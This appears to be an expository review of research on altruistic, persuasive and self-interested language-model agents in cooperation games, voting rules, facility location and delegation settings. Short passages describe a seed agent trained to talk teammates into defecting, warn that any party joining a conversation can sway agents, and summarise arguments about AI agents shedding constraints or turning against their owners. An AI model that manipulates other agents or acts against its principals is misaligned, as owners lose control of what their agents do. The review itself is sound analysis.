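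However, the paper is inconsistent about the opponent. It says that the two teams' combined total fell to zero or below when the seeds could not argue, which implies that it was above zero when they could. That is impossible against an opponent that always defects, so at least some of the results must come from games in which the other team also cooperated.

### Whether the arguments matter

A seed influences its team through both its vote and its arguments. To separate the two, Hsing and colleagues let seeds state how they would vote but not give reasons. With one such seed, cooperation was 38%, compared with 62% when the seed could argue. The researchers conclude that persuasion drives the effect.

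The other results of this test are harder to accept. A team with three or four silent seeds cooperated only 50% of the time, although three seeds that vote to cooperate are a majority and should win every vote. The total score for both teams was exactly zero in these games. This would make sense if the seeded team cooperated in every round, the other team never did, and the 50% is an average over the two. In that case, the fall from 98% to 50% with four seeds would not be evidence about persuasion within a team, and the figure for one silent seed would also need checking.

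Two other results support the persuasion explanation without relying on this test. With one seed in the team, unmodified agents changed their intended votes towards cooperation 61 times after hearing the discussion, and away from it 28 times. The researchers also ran a public goods game with no vote, where a seed can affect others only by what it says and does. The average contribution of the *unmodified* agents rose from 58.5 without seeds to 65.8 with one seed and 73.4 with four. The improvement was much smaller than in the team game, and about half of it came from the first seed.

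Hsing and colleagues also tested whether cooperation lasts without the seeds by replacing them with unmodified agents once a team had settled into a high level of cooperation. Cooperation fell from 93% to 64% in teams that had one seed, and from 100% to 83% in teams that had three. It fell least in stories with a moral reason to cooperate, such as the pandemic, and most in the abstract version and a story about an election. These teams had responded unusually well to their seeds, since average cooperation with a single seed was only 62%. The agents could also still see past results that the seeds had helped produce, so the test doesn't show that they had adopted a lasting preference for cooperation.

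### Other models and larger teams

The seeds also influenced agents built on other models. One Qwen seed raised average cooperation from 65% to 92% in teams of LLaMA-3.1-8B agents, and from 41% to 66% in teams of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B agents. The gain among Mistral agents ranged from 10 to 43 percentage points, depending on the story. With three seeds, cooperation was at least 85% in every story for both models. A LLaMA seed trained by the same method raised cooperation among LLaMA agents from 63% to 97%.

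Larger teams needed a smaller share of seeds. The next table shows cooperation in two stories, one about a trade war and one about sharing computer chips.

| Team size | No seeds | One seed | Two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32%, 38% | 36%, 80% | 72%, 88% |
| 10 | 40%, 42% | 98%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 15 | 52%, 60% | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% |

One agent in fifteen was enough for almost complete cooperation, even though it had to persuade at least seven others to form a majority. Hsing and colleagues suggest that each argument reaches more listeners in a larger team, and that agents who accept it then repeat it. The evidence is again limited, since each number comes from five games. In the smallest team, the same seed raised cooperation by 42 points in one story and by 4 in the other, so the result for ten or fifteen agents may not carry over to other topics.

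It also isn't clear that agents need special training to have this effect. When prompted to maximise everyone's welfare, Kimi-K2 influenced its teammates less than the small seed it had taught, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same prompt, influenced them more than the seed did. Hsing and colleagues argue that prompts specify a goal without teaching the skill of persuasion, but a strong enough model evidently already has that skill.

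### Private trades

Hsing and colleagues also used *Sugarscape*, a simulated world in which agents meet only in pairs, whereas everyone in the team game hears every argument. A hundred agents move around a grid and gather sugar and spice. They need both to survive, but half use up sugar faster and half use up spice faster, so most have to trade. Two agents talk, agree on an exchange, and then each decides whether to hand over what it promised. Afterwards they update written notes about how much they trust others.

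In this world, the paper compared a population of 100 agents that had the seed's training with a population of 100 unmodified agents. Both groups had instructions to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified agents, and 85% of them avoided starvation, compared with 13%. This shows that cooperative training in one game can carry over to another, but the experiment didn't test whether a trained minority can influence the rest.

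To create mixed populations, the researchers put trained agents with altruistic instructions among unmodified agents with neutral instructions. The first three columns of results below are theirs, and the last is an estimate of an unmodified agent's overall success, assuming it is equally likely to meet any other agent.

| Trained altruists | Trades between unmodified agents | The same, late in the run (steps 61–80) | Trades between an altruist and an unmodified agent | All trades of an unmodified agent |
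|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.8% | 17.9% | – | 35% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 9.7% | 82.9% | 44% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 78.4% | 50% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 55.3% | 76.1% | 57% |

With 20% altruists, unmodified agents did not learn to trade better with each other. Late in the run they did worse than in a population without altruists, though many agents had starved by then and the difference could be due to chance. Late trade among unmodified agents improved greatly only with 50% altruists. Hsing and colleagues attribute the difference from the team game to how quickly altruists influence other agents. After several failed trades early on, an agent writes down that others can't be trusted and then turns down later offers. A few altruists don't reach enough agents in time to prevent this.

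The last column is more encouraging about what a small minority of altruists can do. Even when only 20% of agents are altruists, unmodified agents benefit directly, because about a fifth of their trades are with altruists and those trades usually succeed. A few altruists can thus help the others without changing their behavior, as in the public goods game, but the benefit doesn't spread beyond the altruists' own trades.

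### Altruism or persuasion

A seed learns both to vote for cooperation and to argue for it. Cooperating lowers its team's payoff by 3 and raises the other team's by 9, so an altruist would also vote to cooperate if it valued the other team's payoff more than a third as much as its own team's. But the seed's influence comes from its skill at arguing, which can serve any goal. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among LLaMA agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

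A seed agent's altruism determines what it argues for, and its persuasiveness determines how much the other agents change their positions. The altruists in earlier sections could help without persuading anyone, for example by restarting a failed server. A seed agent in a team of five has only one vote, so it achieves nothing unless at least two others vote with it.

The unmodified agents may also have been easy to persuade. In the abstract version of the game, they were instructed to achieve the "MAXIMUM TOTAL POINTS", which could mean their own team's points or both teams' combined. A seed could win votes just by arguing for the second reading. Persuading an agent whose owner had clearly told it to maximise its own team's score would be a harder test, because even a sound argument for cooperating would conflict with its instructions.

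Some owners would want their agents to ignore such arguments. To estimate the effect, suppose each listener votes to cooperate 46% of the time, independently of the others. A team with one seed and four listeners then cooperates in about 62% of rounds, as in the experiment. If one of the four always votes to defect instead, the rate falls to 44%. With two such agents it is 21%, and with three it is zero, because they outvote the seed and the remaining listener.

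That calculation assumes that the stubborn agents keep quiet. The defecting seed shows what could happen if one of them argues back, but Hsing and colleagues didn't put seeds of both kinds in one team, so a designer can't yet know whether the cooperative seed would win the debate. If a seed can influence agents by arguing, so can anyone else who can join the conversation.

### Models that hardly react to one another

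*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that agents will respond to a cooperative example. It tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a game modelled on climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. Players keep what they have left if the pool reaches 120 units; otherwise, they lose all of it with probability $p$.

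The group does best by contributing exactly 120 in total, for example 20 from each player, when $p$ is above one half, and nothing when $p$ is lower. Four of the five models contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even at $p = 0$, where doing so can't improve their own payoff. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced contributions at $p = 0$ in most of them.

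The models also failed to adjust properly to their partners. Some played with scripted partners that either gave nothing, which put the target out of reach, or gave so much that the group would reach it anyway. Any contribution was wasted in both cases, but every model still contributed. In separate questions, several models correctly picked the plan with the higher expected payoff, yet kept contributing the same amounts.

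Huynh and colleagues did not let the agents talk, so their experiment doesn't test persuasion. It suggests that a seed shouldn't rely on leading by example. Getting the others to agree with the seed may not be enough either, since several models could identify which plan had the higher payoff but didn't follow it. But a sentence in the prompt changed how much most of the models contributed when there was no risk, so these models can respond to words even where they ignore other agents' behaviour.

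Groups like these look cooperative but have no margin for error. If all six players contribute exactly 20, they reach the target of 120 only in the last round, and one agent that skips its final contribution leaves the pool at 118. At a risk of 90%, the players can then expect to keep 12 units between them instead of 120. Huynh and colleagues often saw groups fall short this way when they mixed two models in one group.

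A single altruist could prevent this by paying 22 instead of 20. The extra 2 units are wasted if nobody falls short, but they save the group about 108 if one agent skips a payment. The extra payment is worthwhile for an altruist with $w = 1$ if the chance of such a shortfall is above roughly 2%, and for a self-interested agent if it is above 11%. If all six paid 22, they would waste up to 12 units on the same protection. As with the failed server, one altruist is better than six, as long as only one agent is likely to fall short. The altruist has to pay before it knows whether the others will, which takes foresight that the tested models didn't show.

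### The case for making every agent prosocial

If a minority can't be relied on to influence the rest, a designer could instead try *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that works out rules, payments and penalties to make self-interest serve the common good. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that rules alone will fall short and that all agents should therefore be prosocial.

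The core of the argument is that a contract can respond only to what someone can verify. Suppose an agent gains by secretly putting in less effort, and that its work looks the same on record either way. Whatever payment or fine $\tau$ the contract attaches to that record applies in both cases. If $u_{\text{low}}$ and $u_{\text{high}}$ are the agent's payoffs without the contract, the agent still prefers low effort because

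$$u_{\text{low}} + \tau > u_{\text{high}} + \tau$$

whenever $u_{\text{low}} > u_{\text{high}}$. The contract cancels out. The same problem arises when the contract can detect the breach but the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from it.

The general theorem covers contracts that must apply the same rule to certain situations because their terms don't distinguish between them, even though each situation calls for a different action. Huang and colleagues assume that, under any available contract, there is some chance of a situation in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. Self-interested agents then lose at least $p_{\min} \times \gamma$ in welfare on average, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely situation and $\gamma$ is the smallest loss from any outcome that isn't the best.

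The theorem assumes that every contract sometimes fails, which is already close to its conclusion that no contract always succeeds. It is most useful where there is an independent reason to accept the assumption, such as hidden effort or limited penalties. The guaranteed loss can also be tiny, because both factors are minimums.

Huang and colleagues show that altruism can close the gap. They measure altruism by Apt and Schäfer's $\alpha$, which they call $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is large enough and the agents know which action is best, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium even where the contract can't enforce it. However, they give *all* agents the same $\lambda$. The result no longer holds if some agents are left unmodified, because any of those that gain by secretly doing less will still do so.

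Another of their results does extend to mixed populations. They prove that if the best outcome is already an equilibrium for self-interested agents, it remains one at any shared $\lambda$. An agent that deviates alone from the best outcome raises neither its own payoff nor the total, so it has no reason to deviate, whatever its own weight or the others'. A designer can therefore change the weights of any number of agents without destroying such an equilibrium. Altruism can still add a bad equilibrium, however, as in the example of two agents waiting for each other.

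### What a contract leaves to altruism

In one set of experiments, two agents each choose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, and a contract can enforce only the choice to cooperate. Once a contract has made both agents cooperate, the paper's payoff formulas give, for example, the following game.

| | Other makes high effort | Other makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
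| **Low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

Each self-interested agent would rather leave the effort to the other, but would make the effort itself if it were sure the other wouldn't. The contract has turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a volunteer's dilemma. If two identical agents can't coordinate, each makes a high effort one third of the time and has an expected payoff of 8.

| Altruists with $w = 1$ | First agent | Second agent | Total welfare |
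|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| First only | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Making one agent altruistic achieves three quarters of the possible gain but leaves that agent slightly worse off, while making both altruistic benefits both. In this game, two self-interested agents could also get a total of 19 out of a possible 20 if they agreed by contract on who makes the effort.

Huang and colleagues ran such games with five models and counted how often both agents chose the best joint outcome. By this measure, a result of 19 out of 20 counts as a failure. The averages for the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort were as follows.

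| Contract | Instructed to be selfish | No instruction | Instructed to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced by a program | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

The paper emphasises a gap of about 60 points between selfish and prosocial agents in how often they reached the best outcome under an enforced contract. The gap in payoffs is smaller. The selfish agents earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract, and 87% in a stag hunt with hidden effort. When the contract could cover everything that mattered, the gap in reaching the best outcome shrank to 16 points, which could have been due to chance.

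Agents with no instruction about whose payoff to maximise (the middle column) reached the best outcome almost nine times out of ten when they had any contract, even an unenforced one. Without a contract, four of the five models behaved almost exactly like self-interested players. For ordinary models, then, talking and reaching an agreement produced most of the benefit of the prosocial instruction. This fits what Hsing and colleagues found about conversation, and it weakens the claim that a designer has to make every agent prosocial.

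### One selfish agent at the lake

The other experiment uses a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Five agents decide each month how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit. If they leave 50 tons each month, each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, for a combined 600 tons a year. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. In some runs, the growth rate varies at random, so the agents can't write an exact rule in advance.

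Averaged across all contract types, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the lake's fish last about four months longer. Informal agreements added about 30 tons. Enforced contracts did not help, and with a steady growth rate they lowered the catch by 28 tons. The agents had set catch limits far below what the lake could support, and they rarely revised them. Better negotiators might have avoided this, so the result isn't evidence that contracts can't work.

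Huang and colleagues also ran groups with one to four prosocial agents, but they report numerical effects only for the comparison between none and all five. They list as a limitation that a single defecting agent can make the lake collapse while gaining relative to the others, so modifying four agents out of five may not be enough.

Altruists could in principle prevent such a collapse. If one agent takes 30 tons a month, the other four can keep the lake healthy by taking 5 each. The total catch stays at its maximum, but the selfish agent gets a much larger share. An agent that wanted to maximise the total would accept this. The prosocial agents had instructions to maximise the total, so they seem to have failed to work out what that required once another agent was overfishing.

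### When altruists take too little

The best number of altruists can also depend on how much there is to share. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built another shared-resource simulation. Its agents don't know the payoff rules, but they can punish one another, learn from more successful agents and vote on a limit for everyone. The researchers varied whether the resource was plentiful or scarce and whether the agents started out altruistic or selfish.

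In their model, a stock of size $R$ grows each round by

$$rR\left(1 - \frac{R}{K}\right)$$

where $r$ is the growth rate and $K$ is the largest possible stock. Growth is fastest at half the maximum, so the most that agents can take every round without depleting the stock is $rK/4$. With ten agents and $K = 1{,}000$, that is 5 units each if $r = 0.2$ and 10 units each if $r = 0.4$.

Gupta and colleagues define altruism in their rule-based agents by how little an agent is willing to harvest. Suppose altruists take 5 units a round and selfish agents take 10. At $r = 0.2$, only an all-altruist group can last. At $r = 0.4$, ten selfish agents can take 10 each indefinitely, and ten altruists would leave half the available yield unused. At $r = 0.3$, the sustainable average is 7.5, so a half-and-half society gets the most out of the resource, although its selfish members get twice as much as its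 altruists. If every agent also needs 6 units a round to live, the altruists starve in all three cases.

The mixed society does best at $r = 0.3$ only because these altruists hold back even when the resource is plentiful. An altruist that cares about what others receive would take more in that case, since leaving the resource unused helps nobody. Ten such agents could take 7.5 each and do as well as the mixed group, with equal shares.

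Language-model agents don't follow fixed limits of this kind. In the simulation, they read about their own and others' results, judge in words whether someone deserves punishment, and propose and vote on a rule each round. How well they sustained cooperation differed systematically between models, so a mix of altruistic and selfish agents that works with one model needs retesting with another.

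## Voting and other collective decision rules

In most of the games so far, each agent chose its own action, such as which road to take or how many fish to catch. Agents can also combine their preferences using a rule, such as majority vote, that picks one outcome for all of them. According to Rothe, designers of multi-agent systems widely use voting this way. A self-interested agent votes for what suits it best, while an altruist weighs everyone else's payoffs along with its own. One changed ballot can alter the outcome for the whole group, so an altruist that votes against its own interest may also harm agents that never agreed to a sacrifice.

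### Five agents and one vote

Suppose five agents share a server and vote on when to shut it down for maintenance. Three of them value time A at 2 each and time B at 0. The other two value time A at 0 and time B at 9 each. Total welfare is 6 with A and 18 with B, but self-interested agents choose A by three votes to two.

An agent in the majority with altruism weight $w$ values A at $2 + 4w$ and B at $18w$, so it votes for B if $w$ is above 1/7. One such altruist is enough for B to win. Total welfare then triples, but all three agents in the majority lose 2, including the two unmodified ones. If the altruist is instead one of the two agents that prefer B, nothing changes, because it would have voted for B anyway.

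This can't be a Pareto improvement in a single vote, but it can be over many votes. Suppose the payoffs are the same each time, but chance decides which two agents prefer B. The average payoffs per vote are then as follows.

| Altruists among five | Votes won by the better option | Each altruist | Each unmodified agent | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
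| 2 | 90% | 2.7 | 3.8 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 5 | 100% | 3.6 | – | 18 |

A lone altruist gets nothing from any vote. When it is in the majority, it gives up its 2 units by voting for B, and when it is one of the two agents with a lot at stake, the three self-interested agents outvote it. With two altruists, everyone does better than with none. Three altruists can decide every vote, so making the other two agents altruistic adds nothing.

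The altruists have to know how much each option is worth to the others. If the two unmodified agents in the majority falsely claimed that A was worth 9 to each of them, an altruist with $w = 1$ would add up 20 units for A and vote for it.

### How far a vote can fall short

Ballots that only rank the options don't show how much each voter cares. If B were worth 900 to each of the two agents instead of 9, self-interested agents would cast the same ballots and A would still win. The *distortion* of a voting rule is the total welfare of the best option divided by the total welfare of the winner, in the worst case over all possible payoffs. For self-interested voters, every rule that uses only rankings and no randomness has unlimited distortion.

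Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, show that altruism can limit it. In their model, a voter with *public spirit* $\gamma$ ranks the options by

$$(1-\gamma) \times \text{own payoff} + \gamma \times \text{average payoff of all voters}$$

With $n$ voters, this is the same as an altruism weight of

$$w = \frac{\gamma}{n - (n-1)\gamma}$$

A public spirit of 1/2 corresponds to $w \approx 0.17$ among five voters but only about 0.01 among a hundred. Voters in a large electorate therefore need much less concern for each other person to have the same public spirit. The economist McMurray similarly argues that citizens who care only slightly about each of their neighbours vote almost like neutral planners in large elections.

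A vote between two options in which everyone has $\gamma = 1/2$ shows why public spirit limits distortion. A voter who supports the worse option must receive at least as much from it as the gap between the two options' average payoffs, since otherwise concern for others would lead them to vote for the better option. If the worse option wins, at least half the voters support it, so its average payoff is at least half the gap. The better option's average payoff is therefore at most three times as high.

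Flanigan and colleagues extend this reasoning to more than two options. Under *plurality*, the option with the most first places wins. Under *Copeland*, the winner is the option that beats the most others in head-to-head votes. If every voter has at least the public spirit shown, the distortion is at most:

| Public spirit $\gamma$ | Two options, majority vote | Ten options, plurality | Any number of options, Copeland |
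|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.2 | 9 | 41 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |

Copeland's limit on distortion doesn't grow with the number of options, so it is safer for long ballots. Plurality has the better guarantee when there are only ten options and little public spirit. Public spirit doesn't limit distortion under every rule. Under *veto*, where the option with the fewest last places wins, distortion remains unlimited even if every voter has a public spirit just below 1.

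These limits assume that nobody is completely selfish. Flanigan and colleagues also prove that Copeland keeps a finite limit as long as fewer than half the voters are selfish. If the others have $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit rises from 9 to 25 when a quarter of the voters are selfish, and to 121 when 40% are. For plurality, the guarantee requires a smaller share of selfish voters, less than one in ten if there are ten options.

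A minority of altruists therefore cannot guarantee a good outcome, because in a vote between two options a selfish majority can always impose its choice, even if it gains little and the others lose a lot. But the five-agent example shows that a minority can still help a great deal on average, because self-interested voters are often divided and a few altruists can then decide the vote.

Voters don't need exact information for the guarantee to hold. If they all have $\gamma = 0.5$ but overestimate the total welfare of some options by up to a factor of two, the distortion of a two-option vote is at most 6. Flanigan and colleagues leave open whether public spirit makes a vote more or less vulnerable to manipulation by a few voters.

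*The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting*, by Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, applies the idea to votes in which residents choose several public projects that must fit within a budget.

### When altruistic votes lower welfare

Under Copeland and plurality, giving any voter more public spirit never makes the worst case worse. It can still make the result of a particular election worse. Suppose seven agents use plurality to choose among three options with these payoffs:

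| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three agents | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of two agents | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Each of the last two agents | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total welfare | 30 | 20 | 10 |

When all agents are self-interested, A gets three votes and B and C get two each, so A wins and total welfare is 30. If the last two agents instead have an altruism weight of 0.2, they value A at 6, B at 7.2 and C at 6, so they switch from C to B. B then wins by four votes to three, and total welfare falls to 20.

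| Altruists | Winner | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 30 |
| Last two agents, $w = 0.2$ | B | 20 |
| All seven, $w = 0.2$ | B | 20 |
| Last two agents, $w = 1$ | A | 30 |
| All seven, $w = 1$ | A | 30 |

The two slightly altruistic agents moved from the worst option to the second best, which raised their own payoffs from 0 to 4 each. Self-interested agents that voted tactically would have done the same. The harm comes from agents being altruistic enough to abandon C but not enough to choose A.

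Suppose a voting rule chooses among at least three options and never picks one if every voter prefers the same alternative. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, under any such rule, more public spirit lowers welfare in at least one election, unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

### Placing a shared facility

Voting rules do better when payoffs depend on distance, because a voter's distances to two options can't differ by more than the distance between those options. Flanigan and colleagues cite earlier results that limit distortion in this setting to 5 for Copeland and 3 for the best possible rules, even when voters are selfish. *Metric Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Bagheridelouee, Nilipour and colleagues, 2024) adds public spirit to this setting. When all voters are equally public-spirited, the PluralityVeto rule achieves the lowest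 possible distortion.

In a simpler version, agents report where they are on a line and a rule places one facility that they all use. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) gives the example of a distribution centre along a highway. If the rule picks the median report, self-interested agents have no reason to lie. By lying, an agent to the left of the median can only leave the facility where it is or push it further right, away from itself. The median also minimises the agents' total distance to the facility.

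Altruists that care equally about everyone have no reason to lie either if the others are honest, because a false report cannot reduce their own distance or the total distance. The rule therefore chooses the same optimal location whether none, some or all of the agents are made altruistic.

The result changes if altruists care only about their own group. Suppose five depots are at kilometres 0, 3, 5, 9 and 10, and those at 3, 9 and 10 belong to one company. The median is 5, which gives a total distance of 16 km, including 11 km for the company's depots. If only the agent at kilometre 3 cares about its company's total, it will claim to be at kilometre 10. The median then moves to 9, and the company's total falls to 7 km, but the agent's own distance rises from 2 km to 6 km and the total for all five depots rises to 20 km.

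In *Altruism in Facility Location Problems*, Zhou, Chan and Li (2024) study rules for agents that all care about their groups in this way. They show that no rule with a limited worst case can make honesty the best choice whatever the others report, even if all agents belong to a single group. If one member's false report has moved the facility away from the group, another may lie to move it back. Zhou and colleagues therefore require only that honesty be best when everyone else is honest.

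One of their rules uses the median of the largest group. In the example, this puts the facility at kilometre 9 without anyone lying, but the total distance is still 20 km. The next table compares the best guarantees for rules that give no one a reason to lie. A value of 2 means the result is never more than twice the minimum.

| What the designer wants to minimise | Self-interested agents | Agents that all count their groups' total distance |
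|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 1 | at least the number of groups |
| Distance of the farthest agent | 2 | 2 |
| Total or average distance of the worst-off group | – | 3 |

When the objective is total distance, altruism towards groups makes the designer's task harder, and the difficulty grows with the number of groups. Zhou and colleagues don't consider groups in which only some agents are altruistic. In the example, though, the one altruist does as much damage as three would. Once the facility is at kilometre 9, the company's total is as low as it can be, so its other two depots have no reason to lie.

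### Rules for strategic altruists

In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) ask which goals a designer could achieve by choosing any decision rule, not only a vote or a median, when agents act for one another's benefit. In their model, the designer knows which outcomes are desirable for each possible set of preferences, but only the agents know their actual preferences. The designer announces a *mechanism*, which specifies the messages agents may send and the outcome of each combination of messages. The mechanism *implements* the designer's goal if every desirable outcome results from some equilibrium and no equilibrium leads to any other outcome.

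Savva and colleagues use *Berge equilibrium* in place of the usual Nash equilibrium. In a Berge equilibrium, if any one agent's message stays fixed, the other agents can't together produce an outcome that this agent would like better. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation qualifies, because a player always gets more if the other cooperates.

This kind of altruism solves the prisoner's dilemma but makes mechanisms much harder to design. Savva and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the *king-maker rule*, in which agent 1 names agent 2 or agent 3 as king and the king picks the outcome. Suppose their preferences are:

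| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | c | b |
| Agent 2 | a | b | c |
| Agent 3 | b | c | a |

The designer wants both a and b to be possible, since each is the favourite of a potential king. Self-interested agents produce exactly these outcomes. Strategic altruists can't do so under any mechanism:

1. Some Berge equilibrium must lead to b, which is agent 1's worst outcome. The others could improve on it for agent 1 unless agent 1's message leads to b whatever they send.
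2. Another must lead to a, which is agent 3's worst outcome. Agent 3's message there must likewise lead to a whatever the others send.
3. If agent 1 sends the first message and agent 3 sends the second, the outcome would have to be both b and a.

The paper's main theorem generalises this. If agents may rank the outcomes in any order without ties, strategic altruists can implement an efficient goal only if it is dictatorial. A goal is efficient as long as the designer never accepts an outcome when everyone prefers another. For self-interested agents, this holds only in groups of two.

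Savva and colleagues describe dictatorships as the remaining rules, but their argument also excludes dictatorships when there are three or more agents. If agent 1 is the dictator, its favourite outcome is sometimes agent 2's worst, and agent 2's message must then force that outcome. Under other preferences, agent 1's favourite is a different outcome that agent 3 ranks last, and agent 3's message must force that one. The two messages conflict as before. The theorem is still correct, but it leaves no efficient rule for these larger groups.

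The paper also proves that self-interested agents can implement every goal that strategic altruists can, but not the reverse, and calls this loss the "altruism tax". With at least three self-interested agents, a designer can ask everyone to describe the situation and follow the description that all but one agree on. No single agent can then change the result by lying. But in a Berge equilibrium, the designer has to consider that all the agents but one might change their messages together. If two descriptions match and a third differs, the designer can't tell whether one agent has changed its message or two have.

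The result depends on allowing every possible set of preferences. In a matching market where everyone would rather have any partner than stay single, strategic altruists can implement the set of stable matchings. Everyone ranks the outcome where all stay single last, so the designer can use it as the default when messages conflict.

### What carries over to mixed groups

Savva and colleagues compare groups of only strategic altruists with groups of only self-interested agents. The conflict between messages arises because at least two agents can each count on *everyone* else to act for their benefit. If one agent is self-interested, no other agent can count on this, and the proof no longer works. The paper doesn't define an equilibrium for mixed groups, so it doesn't show whether they avoid the problem.

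The theorem also says little about altruists with a weight on others' payoffs. Such an altruist chooses its own action to maximise one objective, while Berge equilibrium describes what several agents could jointly do for another. Savva and colleagues draw this distinction themselves and cite mostly positive results for altruistic preferences, including one in which more altruism brings the supply of a public good closer to the efficient level. (Those results mostly ask for less, because they don't require *every* equilibrium to be desirable.)

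If all agents have $w = 1$, they all rank outcomes by total welfare, so a designer can let any one of them decide. In a mixed group, the designer can give the decision to an altruist. If a single altruist with $w = 1$ made every decision in the five-agent maintenance votes, it would always choose B. Total welfare would be 18 and every agent would average 3.6, the same as with five altruists. Under majority voting, total welfare with one altruist was only 13.2, and the altruist got nothing for itself.

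The designer would have to know which agent is the altruist, and that agent would have to know what is at stake for the others. The other four would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their stakes. Their owners might also refuse to accept the arrangement, even if it worked well. Flanigan and colleagues similarly object that people could see it as undemocratic if the organiser of an election simply picked the option with the highest welfare.

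## Who bears the cost, and whether altruistic agents last

An AI agent usually acts for a person or a company, and an altruistic agent gives up some of its owner's payoff to benefit others. Each owner may therefore want the system to include altruists but hope that other owners supply them. Owners who do supply altruists may switch to self-interested agents when they notice that those agents get higher payoffs.

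### Two passengers choose their cars

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who delegate decisions to agents that interact. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars.

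A self-interested car takes the motorway whatever the other does, so two such cars get 3 each. If one car is an altruist with $w = 1$, it takes the beach road, because that raises the total from 6 to 8. Two identical altruists that can't communicate each take the motorway 80% of the time and average 3.2. The passengers, who choose their cars before the trip, therefore face this game:

| | Other passenger picks an altruistic car | Other passenger picks a self-interested car |
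|---|---|---|
| **Pick an altruistic car** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 6 |
| **Pick a self-interested car** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

Each passenger does best when the other picks an altruistic car. A self-interested car is the better choice whatever the other passenger does, so both pick one and end up with 3. If two altruistic cars could agree to take turns on the motorway, their passengers would average 4, but either passenger could still get 6 by switching to a self-interested car.

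Sourbut and colleagues distinguish *control*, which is how well an agent serves its own principal (the person it acts for), from *cooperation*, which is how well the agents do together. Both depend partly on what the agents want and partly on how capable they are. To measure whether an agent wants what its principal wants, they use

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{u} - u \rVert$$

where $\hat{u}$ lists the principal's payoffs for all outcomes and $u$ lists the agent's, both shifted and rescaled so that only the preferences count. The result is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. A related measure compares each agent's goal with the agents' combined goal. For the cars, the versions used in the paper's experiments give these values:

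| Altruistic cars | First car's alignment with its passenger | Alignment between the cars | Total for both passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.35 | 6 |
| First only | 0.65 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Both | 0.65 | 1.00 | 6.4 |

Altruism brings the cars' goals closer together but moves each altruistic car's goals away from its own passenger's, unless that passenger cares equally about both passengers. But Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if each agent fully shares the goals of the person it acts for and makes no mistakes, the agents can still lose almost all the achievable welfare.

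Surveys suggest that people reason like these passengers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked US residents about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave the self-sacrificing car a median of 50 points when judging what other people's cars should do, but 33 when judging what they would buy. The purchases were hypothetical and lives were at stake, so owners might accept smaller sacrifices more readily.

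### The argument from selection

If owners copy whoever does best, altruists last only if they earn as much as other agents. In the ten-agent public goods game, four altruists made everyone better off, but the unmodified agents gained more. An altruist's owner therefore has a reason to switch to an unmodified agent, and if one does, the other three altruists end up worse off than if there were no altruists.

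The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made a broader argument of this kind in 2023, which Ao and Wu (2026) summarise in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. By their account, he argues that an unconstrained agent can behave responsibly when that is useful, and can also take profitable options that a constrained agent has given up. Competition may therefore favour agents with fewer constraints, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

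Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is more like domestication than natural selection. People choose which systems to keep and copy, and they may prefer docile ones, as breeders do with animals. Boudry and Friederich accept that selfish traits could spread if AI systems reproduced on their own and competed without this human control. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes an exchange with three researchers who defended the evolutionary warning in the journal *PNAS*.

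Domestication is a good answer to the fear that agents will turn against their owners. It does less to support altruism towards outsiders, because owners select for what benefits themselves. Guard dogs, for instance, are domesticated but bred to keep strangers away. In the car example, passengers who choose carefully will choose self-interested cars.

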